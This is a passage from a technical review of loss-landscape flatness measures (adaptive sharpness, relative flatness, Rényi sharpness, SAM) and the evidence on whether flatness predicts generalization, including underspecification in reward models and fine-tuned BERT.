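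Adaptive sharpness corrects only for rescaling. In a basic attention layer, it can still change when the query weights are mixed with one another and the mixing is undone in the key weights. Kwon and colleagues note that sharpness in ReLU networks also depends on shifts in the biases, the constants that a network adds to its units. Removing this dependence requires a fixed search range for biases instead of one proportional to their size, which gives up the protection against rescaling.

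A strictly proportional rule also never moves a weight of zero, however much the loss depends on it. The practical version adds a small constant to each weight's range for numerical stability. This makes the measure partly sensitive to rescaling again, because a rescaling can make a weight so small that the constant alone allows it to be reduced to zero. Keskar and colleagues' box was also wider for larger weights but had a minimum width, so Dinh and colleagues' construction applies to it.

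Kwon and colleagues also give a generalization bound in terms of adaptive sharpness. The bound's other term depends on the size of the weights, so rescaling a network can change the bound even though it doesn't change the adaptive sharpness.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the features that a layer receives from the layers before it. Let $\phi$ be the vector of features for some input, $w$ the layer's weight matrix, and $A$ a matrix that distorts the features slightly. Then

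$$w(\phi + A\phi) = (w + wA)\,\phi$$

Distorting the features has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by $wA$. This equivalence connects changes in the parameters to changes in the data, a connection the argument from flatness otherwise lacks. It covers only small distortions of the features around training examples, not arbitrary shifts in distribution.

To turn it into a measure, they multiply curvatures by the weights they belong to:

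$$\kappa(w) = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\, \mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here $w_s$ is the row of weights into neuron $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of second derivatives that pairs row $s$ with row $s'$. Lower values indicate a flatter loss. For the second layer of the two-weight network, the measure multiplies $w_2^2$ by the curvature, $w_1^2$, and their product is 1 at every solution.

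Rescaling whole layers doesn't change relative flatness. Neither does rescaling single neurons, except the ones that produce the features $\phi$. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first rescaling each feature according to how much it varies over the training examples. Relative flatness describes one layer at a time, so the result can depend on the choice of layer.

The link between relative flatness and generalization requires that the training examples represent the data well and that the correct label stays the same when the features change slightly. In a synthetic test, relative flatness stopped tracking generalization once the second condition failed. The theory also assumes that every input has a single correct label, which fits preference data poorly because labelers often disagree about which answer is better.

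In *FAM*, Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023) add relative flatness to the training loss as a penalty. For large layers, they use an approximation that takes less compute, which Petzka and others proposed in 2019: the squared size of the layer's weights multiplied by the trace of its Hessian. Rescaling whole layers still leaves this measure unchanged, but rescaling single neurons can change it, because the product includes terms that multiply one neuron's weights by another's curvature.

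A 2026 extension adapts relative flatness to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, study the last block of such a network, where a convolutional layer computes a map of scores for each class and the network averages each map over the image. For one image, the trace of the Hessian for this layer is exactly

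$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \Big(\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\Big)\,\lVert\bar\phi\rVert^2$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average patch of features. The formula avoids the random error of the Hutchinson method and is much faster. In one test it took 0.005 seconds, against 3.7 for Hutchinson with 500 random vectors.

The paper's flatness measure multiplies each class's share of this trace by the squared size of the class's filter. It omits the terms of relative flatness that pair one class with another, which can change the result. Suppose there are two classes with filters of 1 and 0, and the average feature is 1. The class probabilities are 73% and 27%, and both the full and the shortened sum are 0.197. Adding 10 to both filters raises both class scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. The full sum stays at 0.197, but the shortened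 one rises to 43.5. The paper presents its measure as invariant to rescaling neurons, but rescaling the incoming features can also change it, just as it can change the original measure when the features haven't been standardized.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, drop the overall size of the curvature and keep only how unevenly it is spread. They divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the sum of all of them, giving shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread:

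$$-H_\alpha = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

The order $\alpha$, which is separate from the scaling factor above, sets how much weight large shares get. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the layer's spectrum.

With curvatures of 100 and 1 and an order of 0.5, the Rényi sharpness is −0.18. With two equal curvatures it is −0.69, which counts as flatter, whether both are 1 or both are 100. This is a large departure from the original description-length argument, which depended on how precisely one must specify each weight. A layer with curvatures of 100 in every direction needs more precision than one with curvatures of 1.

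Rescaling a whole layer multiplies its Hessian by a constant, which cancels when each curvature is expressed as a share of the layer's total. The shares can change, however, when only one neuron is rescaled. Suppose a layer has two neurons with one incoming weight each, both with curvature 1. Shrinking one of these weights tenfold and enlarging that neuron's outgoing weight to match changes the curvatures to 100 and 1. The Rényi sharpness rises from −0.69 to −0.18, although the network still computes the same function.

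Zhang and colleagues discard the trace because a linear change of coordinates can give it any value without altering the shares. By that standard, the shares are not intrinsic either, because if all the curvatures are positive, another linear change of coordinates makes them all equal to 1.

### SAM can lower sharpness by raising confidence

These repairs target changes that leave the function alone. A change in confidence alters the function, so they don't remove its effect. The two examples give the following values, with $\rho=0.1$ for both measures that use a search radius:

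| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) | Preference, $w=1$ | Preference, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 0.197 | 0.0066 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.0007 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.0043 |
| Relative flatness | 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.166 |

Relative flatness changes little in the preference example only because of the particular weights chosen. It rises to 0.42 at $w=2$ and falls to 0.0045 at $w=10$. Rényi sharpness is uninformative in a layer with a single weight, which has only one curvature to measure. In a larger reward model, extra confidence leaves Rényi sharpness unchanged only if it lowers the curvature of every comparison by the same factor.

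Confidence matters in practice because training can exploit it. SAM had worked well on images, but Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that it made language models worse when they trained them from scratch on web text. To find out why, they split the Hessian into two parts. For a single prediction,

$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J \;+\; \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla^2 f_k$$

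The $f_k$ are the logits, the scores a network gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities $p_k$. The matrix $J$ holds the slopes of the logits with respect to the weights, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The first part shrinks towards zero as the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, even if that token is wrong. It is the many-option version of the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ in the preference example. The second part shrinks when predictions become more accurate, or when the logits become closer to linear in the weights.

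Singh and colleagues then measured how much each part contributed to SAM's pressure towards lower sharpness. In image models, the two contributions were comparable for most of training. In language models, the first part dominated almost from the start. The two also tended to oppose each other, so SAM could reduce the total while barely reducing the second part, or even increasing it.

Functional SAM changes one step of the method. An ordinary gradient is the product $J^\top(p-y)$ of the slopes and the prediction errors. SAM computes both factors at the uphill point $w+\hat\epsilon$. Functional SAM computes the slopes there but keeps the errors from the original point:

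$$g = J(w+\hat\epsilon)^\top\,\big(p(w)-y\big)$$

In the preference example, the gradient in ordinary training at $w=1$ has size 0.27 and pushes $w$ upwards. SAM with a radius of 0.5 instead uses the gradient at $w=0.5$, where the model is less confident and the gradient has size 0.38, so it pushes confidence up about 40% harder. Functional SAM gives 0.27 again because the slope of $wx$ with respect to $w$ is the same everywhere. DPO's loss has the same form, so applying SAM to it also strengthens the push towards higher confidence.

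The version that worked best also adjusts the uphill step using statistics that the optimizer, AdamW, already keeps for each weight. For a model with 24 million parameters, the results were:

| Training method | Loss on held-out text | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Adjusted Functional SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM had the smallest top eigenvalue but the worst loss. The trace was a better guide to which method had the lowest loss, but SAM still ranked ahead of AdamW on that measure. Functional SAM's gain persisted in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, where its loss was 2.61, compared with 2.63 for AdamW. Each method ran for the same number of steps, but SAM and Functional SAM need about twice as much computation per step. Functional SAM's uphill step also still depends on the scale of the weights, so the method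 addresses the problem of confidence but leaves the problem of rescaling largely unsolved.

### Invariance is not enough

The opening premise fails for the plain measures, and the repaired ones satisfy it only for the symmetries they remove. Even full invariance would not by itself make a measure informative, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call invariance necessary but not sufficient. For example, the volume around every minimum is infinite under any rescaling, so it can't distinguish one solution from another.

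A less trivial candidate is the lowest sharpness that a network has in any of its equivalent forms. In the two-weight example this is 2 for every solution. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows why this measure can fail too. In some settings with two-layer ReLU networks, flatness provably implies generalization, but in others some of the flattest possible solutions do not generalize. These solutions are also the flattest among their own equivalents, so the invariant measure would give them the best possible score. In one of the latter settings, SAM-like methods still found solutions that generalized, so something other than low sharpness must have led them there.

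## Does flatness predict performance on similar data?

Developers can measure how a model performs on data like its training data by testing it on held-out examples. This is more precise than any measure of sharpness, so they don't need flatness for that purpose. Whether flatness predicts this performance still matters, because a link that holds where developers can test it gives some reason to trust flatness where no test exists. If the link fails even here, the rest of the argument has weak support.

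### Ranking thousands of networks

Early evidence for the link came from small sets of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000. They chose three values for each of seven training settings and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which gave 2,187 networks. The rest came from repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers. The researchers compared about 40 measures with the *generalization gap*, which is the test error minus the training error. They aimed to stop each network at the same training loss, 0.01, so that a measure couldn't track the gap just by reflecting how well each network fit its training data.

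They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the sharper network also had the larger gap. The score is the share of pairs where this holds minus the share where it doesn't, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and 0.5 means the measure ranks 75% of pairs correctly.

A measure can get a decent score without explaining much. Deeper networks generalized better in this collection, so a measure based only on depth, with ties broken at random, would have scored 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed $\tau$ within groups of networks that differed in just one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this stricter score, the depth-only measure gets 0.11.

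Sharpness did better than any other family of measures. The researchers measured it by finding the largest worst-case change to the weights that kept the training error below 10%. A plain version that also accounts for the overall size of the weights scored 0.40 overall and on the stricter average. A version that measured changes in proportion to each weight, much like adaptive sharpness, scored 0.48 overall and 0.52 on the stricter average, which is about as good as ranking the networks by their true gaps after adding random errors of two percentage points. A well-known bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.54 overall, so it usually ranked networks the wrong way round.

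The scores for individual settings are less impressive. The "Setting alone" column shows scores for ranking the networks without sharpness, using only a rule of thumb about the setting, such as that smaller batches give smaller gaps.

| Setting varied | Setting alone | Plain sharpness | Proportional sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
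| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Optimizer | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and depth, measuring sharpness was about as informative as knowing how the network was trained. Sharpness clearly failed for dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout almost always narrowed the gap, but plain sharpness tended to rise with it, and the proportional version was only slightly better than guessing.

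Jiang and colleagues also measured how much sharpness helps predict which of two networks generalizes better when up to two of their settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the proportional measure scored 0.054 in its worst case. For comparison, the true generalization gap with random errors of five percentage points scored 0.050. Sharpness therefore carried some information beyond any two of the settings.

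All of these networks were fairly small convolutional image classifiers. The study left out data augmentation because many networks couldn't reach the target loss with it. Keskar and colleagues had already found that augmentation produced sharp but accurate solutions, so the study excluded a known case in which sharpness didn't indicate poor performance.

### Averages can hide reversals

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) repeated the ranking exercise. They took two training recipes that differed in a single setting, trained ten copies of each from different random seeds, and counted how often a measure ranked the resulting 100 pairs wrongly. They did this for 24 measures and many pairs of recipes, about 1.6 million comparisons in total. They judged each measure by its worst pair of recipes rather than its average, because a measure that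 is right for nine pairs of recipes and always wrong for a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but will mislead anyone who relies on it for the tenth.

Each of the 24 measures ranked all the pairs the wrong way round for at least one change of recipe. This is a severe test, since one bad case out of hundreds is enough to fail it, and some measures based on flatness did well in most cases. But a severe test seems appropriate for certifying a model, because a developer usually won't know whether their model is one of the exceptions.

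Noise alone does not explain the failures. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the two recipes generalized about equally well, leaving only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons that varied width. Among comparisons that varied depth, one flatness measure was reliable when networks grew from three to four layers and completely wrong when they grew from four to five. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, no measure did much better than chance on average across depth changes, although sharpness had performed best when depth changed in the earlier study. The two groups had trained different networks; for example, most of the earlier ones used dropout and none of the later ones did. So even the average success of sharpness depends on which networks a study includes. Wen and colleagues cite later work by Andriushchenko and colleagues that found only a weak correlation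 between sharpness and generalization in many modern networks.

### The same settings change both

A correlation between flatness and generalization could have two explanations. A smaller batch might lead to a flatter solution, which generalizes better because it is flat. Or a smaller batch might flatten the solution and separately improve generalization, in which case flattening the solution by other means would not help it generalize.

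There are good reasons to expect common causes. High learning rates and the noisy gradients of small batches both steer training away from narrow valleys. Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of the noise in their study of language-model pre-training. Under idealized assumptions, including a tiny learning rate, the chance that training ends up in a particular valley $i$ is

$$P(i)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{L_i}{\tau}-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H_i\Big)$$

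Here $L_i$ is the loss at the bottom of valley $i$, and $\det H_i$ is the product of its curvatures. The noise level $\tau$, which is unrelated to Kendall's $\tau$, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose a model has one parameter and two valleys, one with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and the other with a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. With $\tau=0.01$, training ends in the wide valley 79% of the time. With $\tau=0.001$, it ends in the deep, narrow one more than 99.9% of the time.

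The usual correlation can reverse. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, larger batches led to narrower valleys but also to a lower loss on held-out text. This comparison has its own confounder. Every run had 20,480 updates, so models with larger batches were trained on more text, which improves a model however sharp its solution is. The runs with the largest batches, of 7.8 million tokens, used about 160 billion tokens in total, while those with the smallest used only 10 billion.

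A better-controlled experiment changed the noise partway through training. Raising the batch size sixteenfold, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold, and doing both fourfold all reduce the noise by the same factor, and they gave nearly identical curves for the loss on held-out text. Cutting the learning rate only fourfold gave a different curve. Runs that reduced the noise late in training by raising the batch size ended with a lower held-out loss than runs that kept their small batches. According to the formula, the runs with reduced noise should end in narrower valleys.

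This doesn't directly contradict the results on image classifiers, because Jiang and colleagues compared networks with almost the same training loss, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models differed in how well they had fitted the text. But it does mean a flatter model is not necessarily better, even on familiar data, if its flatness came with a higher loss.

### What gains from SAM can show

To separate these explanations, researchers have to change flatness and see whether generalization changes too. The cleanest way is to rescale a network's layers, which changes its plain sharpness but not its generalization. Plain sharpness therefore can't be a direct cause of good generalization, though it may still correlate with some property of the learned function that is a direct cause.

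Dziugaite and colleagues draw a parallel with a much simpler method, the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. Training picks the smallest weights that give every training example at least a fixed score on the correct side of the boundary. The method's error has a provable upper bound that grows with the size of the weights. Multiplying the trained weights by ten makes the bound ten times worse but leaves every classification unchanged. The size of the weights is therefore informative only because training picks the smallest weights that meet the requirement.

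SAM is a different kind of intervention because it changes the whole course of training. When it improves test accuracy, the cause may be flatness or something else that SAM changes. A failure to improve accuracy would also be ambiguous because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, ordinary training may already favour the property in question, so that adding more pressure towards it makes no difference.

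Wen and colleagues constructed cases that separate these possibilities. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each 1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. A network has to learn to ignore the other values. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained with a version of SAM that uses one example at a time, which in theory lowers the trace.

In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, every flattest solution generalizes once there are somewhat more training examples than values in each example. With 100 training examples of 30 values each, SAM found a flattest solution that made no errors on test data. Ordinary gradient descent with weight decay did too, and sharpness fell during training even though this method doesn't target it. The proof works by showing that the flattest solutions must have small weights, so small weights could explain the result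 equally well.

When the hidden units have biases, the flattest solutions don't always generalize. A hidden unit can add up the 30 input values with signs chosen so that every term is +1 for one training example. The sum is then 30 for that example and at most 28 for any other input, so a bias of −29 makes the unit active for that example only. A network with one such unit for each of 100 training examples fits the training data perfectly and returns zero for the other billion or so possible inputs. Wen and colleagues proved that a memorizing network like this can be as flat as any solution. Another equally flat solution gets every input right. In their experiments, SAM failed to generalize in this type of network.

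The most informative case is a network that rescales its hidden activity to a fixed length, a simplified form of the layer normalization in language models. Here too, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, but SAM still found an equally flat one that generalizes. The reason could be SAM's path through the landscape or some bias that nobody has identified yet. SAM could improve performance on a real task for the same kind of reason, so such an improvement is weak evidence that flatness is responsible.

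### A flat minimum that learned nothing

Wen and colleagues' memorizing networks depend on the details of the architecture. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that flat minima can also generalize poorly when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Convex losses are usually the easiest setting for learning theory.

Their construction builds on an older example. Each data point is a list of zeros and ones decided by fair coin flips, and the model has one weight $w_i$ for each position in the list. The loss on a data point $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i w_i^2$, so a weight affects the loss only if the data point has a one in its position. The best model sets every weight to zero. With 10 training examples and 1,024 positions, there is a 63% chance that at least one position is zero in all ten examples. The training loss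 doesn't depend on that position's weight, so a model that sets it to 1 and every other weight to zero has zero training loss. But half of all new examples have a one in that position, so the model's average loss on new data is 0.25.

Schliserman and colleagues modify the loss to make this bad solution flat in every direction:

$$f(w,z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\Big(0,\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i w_i^2+v^2}\;-\rho\Big)^2$$

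The extra weight $v$ is used in every example, and $\rho$ sets the radius of a flat region. With $\rho=0.1$, the bad model can move by up to 0.1 in any direction without raising its training loss, yet its average loss on new data is about 0.20. A second model has $v=0.1$ and all its other weights at zero. It lies on the edge of the flat region, so any increase in $v$ raises the loss and the model counts as sharp, but its loss is zero on every possible example.

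The bad model is flat because its training data has no examples that test the weight it got wrong, so changing that weight doesn't change the training loss. The same would be true of a reward model with a weight that matters only for a kind of answer its labelers never saw.

In practice, this kind of failure should usually be small on similar data. The number of positions the construction needs doubles with each additional example, so 50 examples would require about $10^{15}$ weights. It needs so many because a feature that appears in half of all data is very unlikely to be absent from a large sample. Rare features are often absent, but they contribute little to the average loss on similar data. A feature absent from 10,000 examples probably occurs in fewer than one in 3,000. The failure could become large if the new data contained the feature more often.

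Schliserman and colleagues also studied methods designed to find flat minima, including gradient descent on the exact worst loss within a distance $r$ of the current weights, which SAM approximates. They built a loss on which each step of this method moves the model a distance of $\eta(r-\rho)$ towards a bad minimum, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the radius of the flat region. Each step goes in a new perpendicular direction, so after $T$ steps the model has moved by $\eta(r-\rho)\sqrt{T}$. With a learning rate of 0.25, a search radius 0.01 larger than the flat region and 10,000 steps, that distance is 0.25. The method can therefore reach a flat minimum that does badly on new data, in a setting where ordinary gradient descent has the best possible guarantee. SAM can end at a sharp minimum even when a perfectly flat one exists.

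These are worst cases, with specially designed losses and particular step sizes and search radii. They rule out a general theorem that flat minima generalize, but they don't show how often flat minima fail to generalize in ordinary training.

### When the flattest solutions generalize

Proving that flatness predicts performance on similar data requires assumptions about the data. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) assume a *multi-index model*, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input. For example, the label might depend on only five weighted sums of 10,000 input features. They also assume Gaussian inputs, as many examples as input dimensions, and a two-layer network with ReLU or similar units and more hidden units than examples.

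To deal with rescaling, Vardhan and colleagues give each network the lowest trace that it has in any of its rescaled forms. For ReLU units, a short calculation shows what this measures. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have length $\alpha$ and its outgoing weight is $a/\alpha$. With $d$ input dimensions, the unit adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2+\tfrac{1}{2}d\,a^2/\alpha^2$ to the trace. This is smallest when $\alpha^2=|a|\sqrt d$, where it equals $|a|\sqrt d$. The sharpness of the whole network is therefore about

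$$\sqrt d\,\sum_j |a_j|$$

A network whose hidden units respond to the wrong directions needs large outgoing weights to fit the labels. Vardhan and colleagues show that, with ReLU units, a natural class of such networks is at least about $\sqrt n$ times as sharp as the flattest possible fit, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples that is a factor of 100, and no rescaling can remove it. They also give conditions under which every network that fits the data and is within a constant factor of the lowest sharpness has a test loss that approaches the best possible as $n$ grows.

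The conditions are demanding. The label must be a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, and a network of the same type must be able to reproduce that sum almost exactly. The labels must also be nearly free of noise. With 10,000 examples, 20,000 hidden units and labels of size around 1, the noise must be below roughly 0.00007, up to a constant factor. Human preferences are far noisier, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's labelers show.

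The result also may not apply to trained networks, because its formula for sharpness replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs. This is safe only if the hidden weights don't depend on the particular examples, and training makes them depend on the examples. When there are no more examples than input dimensions, one can choose a ReLU unit for each example that is active only on that example. A network made of these units memorizes the labels. With suitable scaling, its trace is the average of $2\lVert x_i\rVert\,|y_i|$ over the examples, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label, which is the lowest possible for a network of this type that fits the data. This construction works with continuous inputs too, although Vardhan and colleagues attribute the earlier counterexamples to their discrete inputs.

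Their simulations avoid the issue by drawing the hidden weights at random and fitting only the outgoing ones. The flattest solution generalized for every type of unit they tried when the label depended on several directions, and for every type except ReLU when it depended on one. Together, the theory and simulations are reasonable evidence that flatness favours networks with relevant features over networks with random irrelevant ones, but they don't show that flatness detects memorization in general.

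### Flatness and delayed generalization

Some networks fit their training data perfectly long before they begin to do well on test data, a pattern called *grokking*. This delay lets researchers separate the changes that accompany generalization from those that accompany fitting the training data. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses grokking to compare relative flatness with *neural collapse*, in which the features that a network computes for examples of the same class cluster tightly and the classes spread evenly apart. Both tend to appear late in training and often accompany good generalization.

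They trained a small transformer on modular addition, using half of the possible sums for training and the other half for testing. The features began to cluster while the network was still only memorizing. The relative flatness measure, for which lower values mean flatter, stayed high throughout memorization and dropped sharply around the time test accuracy began to rise. Taleghani and colleagues also report that their version of the measure correlates strongly with the generalization gap in convolutional image classifiers.

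Timing can't show which change caused which, so Han and colleagues also intervened. First they added a term to the training loss of an image classifier that discouraged clustering. The features stayed spread out, but neither test accuracy nor relative flatness suffered. Neural collapse is therefore unnecessary for generalization, at least in this network. Next they added a term that rewarded sharpness instead, and accuracy on held-out images fell:

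| Held-out accuracy | With the reward for sharpness | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 60% | about 78% |
| ImageNet-100 | about 38% | about 43% |

When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered, with some help from standard regularization. On CIFAR-10, the relative flatness measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. Two small language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences behaved similarly.

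This is better evidence than a correlation, but the claim that flatness is necessary goes too far. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100, so the networks that Han and colleagues pushed towards sharp solutions still generalized a good deal. The intervention also changed more than flatness. In the last layer, relative flatness depends on how confident the network is, through the same factor $\hat y(1-\hat y)$ as in Taleghani and colleagues' formula. Han and colleagues note that their reward for sharpness works only while predictions are uncertain, so it conflicts with the ordinary training loss. Some of the accuracy may therefore have been lost because the reward interfered with fitting the training data. Their proof that neural collapse leads to flatness also depends on confidence, because its bound shrinks to zero as the last layer's weights grow and the network becomes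 more confident.

The theory behind relative flatness also assumes representative training data, because a network can be flat around all its training examples and still misclassify test examples. In the grokking experiments, an estimate of how representative the features were improved only when generalization began, so flatness was not the only thing that changed then.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that encouraging relative flatness doesn't substantially improve generalization, perhaps because ordinary training already finds solutions that are flat enough. They suggest using relative flatness to diagnose models rather than as a general training target.

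## Equal training loss, different behaviour

Models can match on all data like their training data and still behave differently on other data, so even a perfect predictor of performance on similar data would not tell us whether learned values will generalize. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a line or plane of solutions.

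### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by weighing two features: whether it is accurate, and how confident it sounds. The designers want it to reward accuracy. In the training data, every accurate answer has an accuracy of 1 and a confidence of 3, and should score 1. Inaccurate answers have zero for both features, so they score zero whatever the weights are. With a weight $w_p$ on confidence (the proxy) and $w_t$ on accuracy (the intended feature), the loss on the accurate answers is

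$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(3w_p + w_t - 1)^2$$

Every pair of weights with $3w_p + w_t = 1$ has zero loss. The Hessian is the same at all of them:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 10 and 0, so all four plain measures of sharpness give every solution the same score. This happens in any linear model with squared error, because the Hessian then depends only on the inputs. Yet the solutions disagree completely once the features separate:

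| Solution ($w_p$, $w_t$) | Largest eigenvalue | Adaptive sharpness ($\rho=0.1$) | Relative flatness | Score if accurate but hesitant | Score if confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (0, 1) | 10 | 0.0050 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence only (⅓, 0) | 10 | 0.0050 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero (0.3, 0.1) | 10 | 0.0041 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The measures that correct for rescaling don't help. Adaptive sharpness is the same for the two pure solutions and lower for mixtures of them. Relative flatness, where lower means flatter, is nine times lower for the confidence-only solution, but only because a larger feature needs a smaller weight. Rescaling the features first so that they vary equally, as Petzka and colleagues recommend, makes the two pure solutions equally flat by this measure.

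The training data does not determine which solution the model learns along the direction of zero curvature. Raising $w_p$ by 0.1 and lowering $w_t$ by 0.3 changes no training score, because confidence and accuracy always occur together in the training answers. Adding one confident but wrong answer, with a correct score of zero, would add $\tfrac{1}{2}(3w_p)^2$ to the loss. Only the accuracy-only solution would then have zero loss. In this case, the example that determines which rule the model learns would also remove the flat direction.

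Without such data, the outcome depends on where training starts. Each step of gradient descent changes $w_p$ three times as much as $w_t$, so $w_p - 3w_t$ stays constant. A model that starts at zero ends up getting nine-tenths of its score from confidence, and a model that starts with some leaning towards either feature keeps that leaning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a stronger effect in deep networks, which can rely on an easily available feature more than on one that predicts the label better.

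The example is limited because curvature can differ between solutions in a nonlinear network. Suppose each weight is a product of two weights, so that $w_p = u_p v_p$ and $w_t = u_t v_t$. In their flattest forms, the accuracy-only solution has a largest eigenvalue of 2, and the confidence-only solution has one of 6. A method that found the flattest solution would make the model reward accuracy, as the designers wanted. But this result depends on the scale of confidence relative to accuracy. If confidence were ⅓ instead of 3 whenever accuracy was 1, the confidence-only solution would have a largest eigenvalue of 0.67 and would be the flattest. Training also may not find the flattest solution. With the original scales, gradient descent with small steps, starting with all four weights at 0.01, ends with more than 99% of the score coming from confidence.

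### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed the same problem in a real language model. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

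On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it will conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

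All the runs did badly on passive sentences, though, and none got more than 4% right. For example, they wrongly inferred from "the senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. The training recipe consistently led to a wrong rule here, so training more copies and choosing the best one would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues likewise distinguish failures that vary between identically trained models from failures that the models share. A shared failure can arise because a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

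McCoy and colleagues suggested that BERT's loss surface has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, but they didn't examine the surface itself.

### Basins in the loss landscape

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) did examine it in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the same 100 models. For each pair of models, they measured the MNLI loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, $\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$. Two models are *linearly connected* if the loss doesn't rise along the line; if it does, there is a barrier between them. The researchers grouped the models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair.

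The models fell into two clusters, or basins. The 12 models in the smaller cluster behaved as though word order hardly mattered, and averaged 10% on the HANS examples that test the word-overlap shortcut. The others averaged 30% and seemed sensitive to syntax, though they used other shortcuts. A model's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy much better than its sharpness did.

This is some of the best evidence that the loss landscape can reveal what rule a model has learned. The training loss alone was enough to find the barriers. In a similar experiment on recognizing duplicate questions, models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training went on, so it might be possible to tell early which rule a model will end up with.

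Researchers still have to test the models to find out which basin's models learned the right rule. The larger basin isn't always the better one. On a grammar task, 47 of 48 models shared a basin, but the one outside it generalized best to new kinds of sentences. The two MNLI clusters also differed slightly in ordinary accuracy (84.4% and 83.9%), so the basins may partly reflect general model quality. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pre-training, showed no clear clusters.

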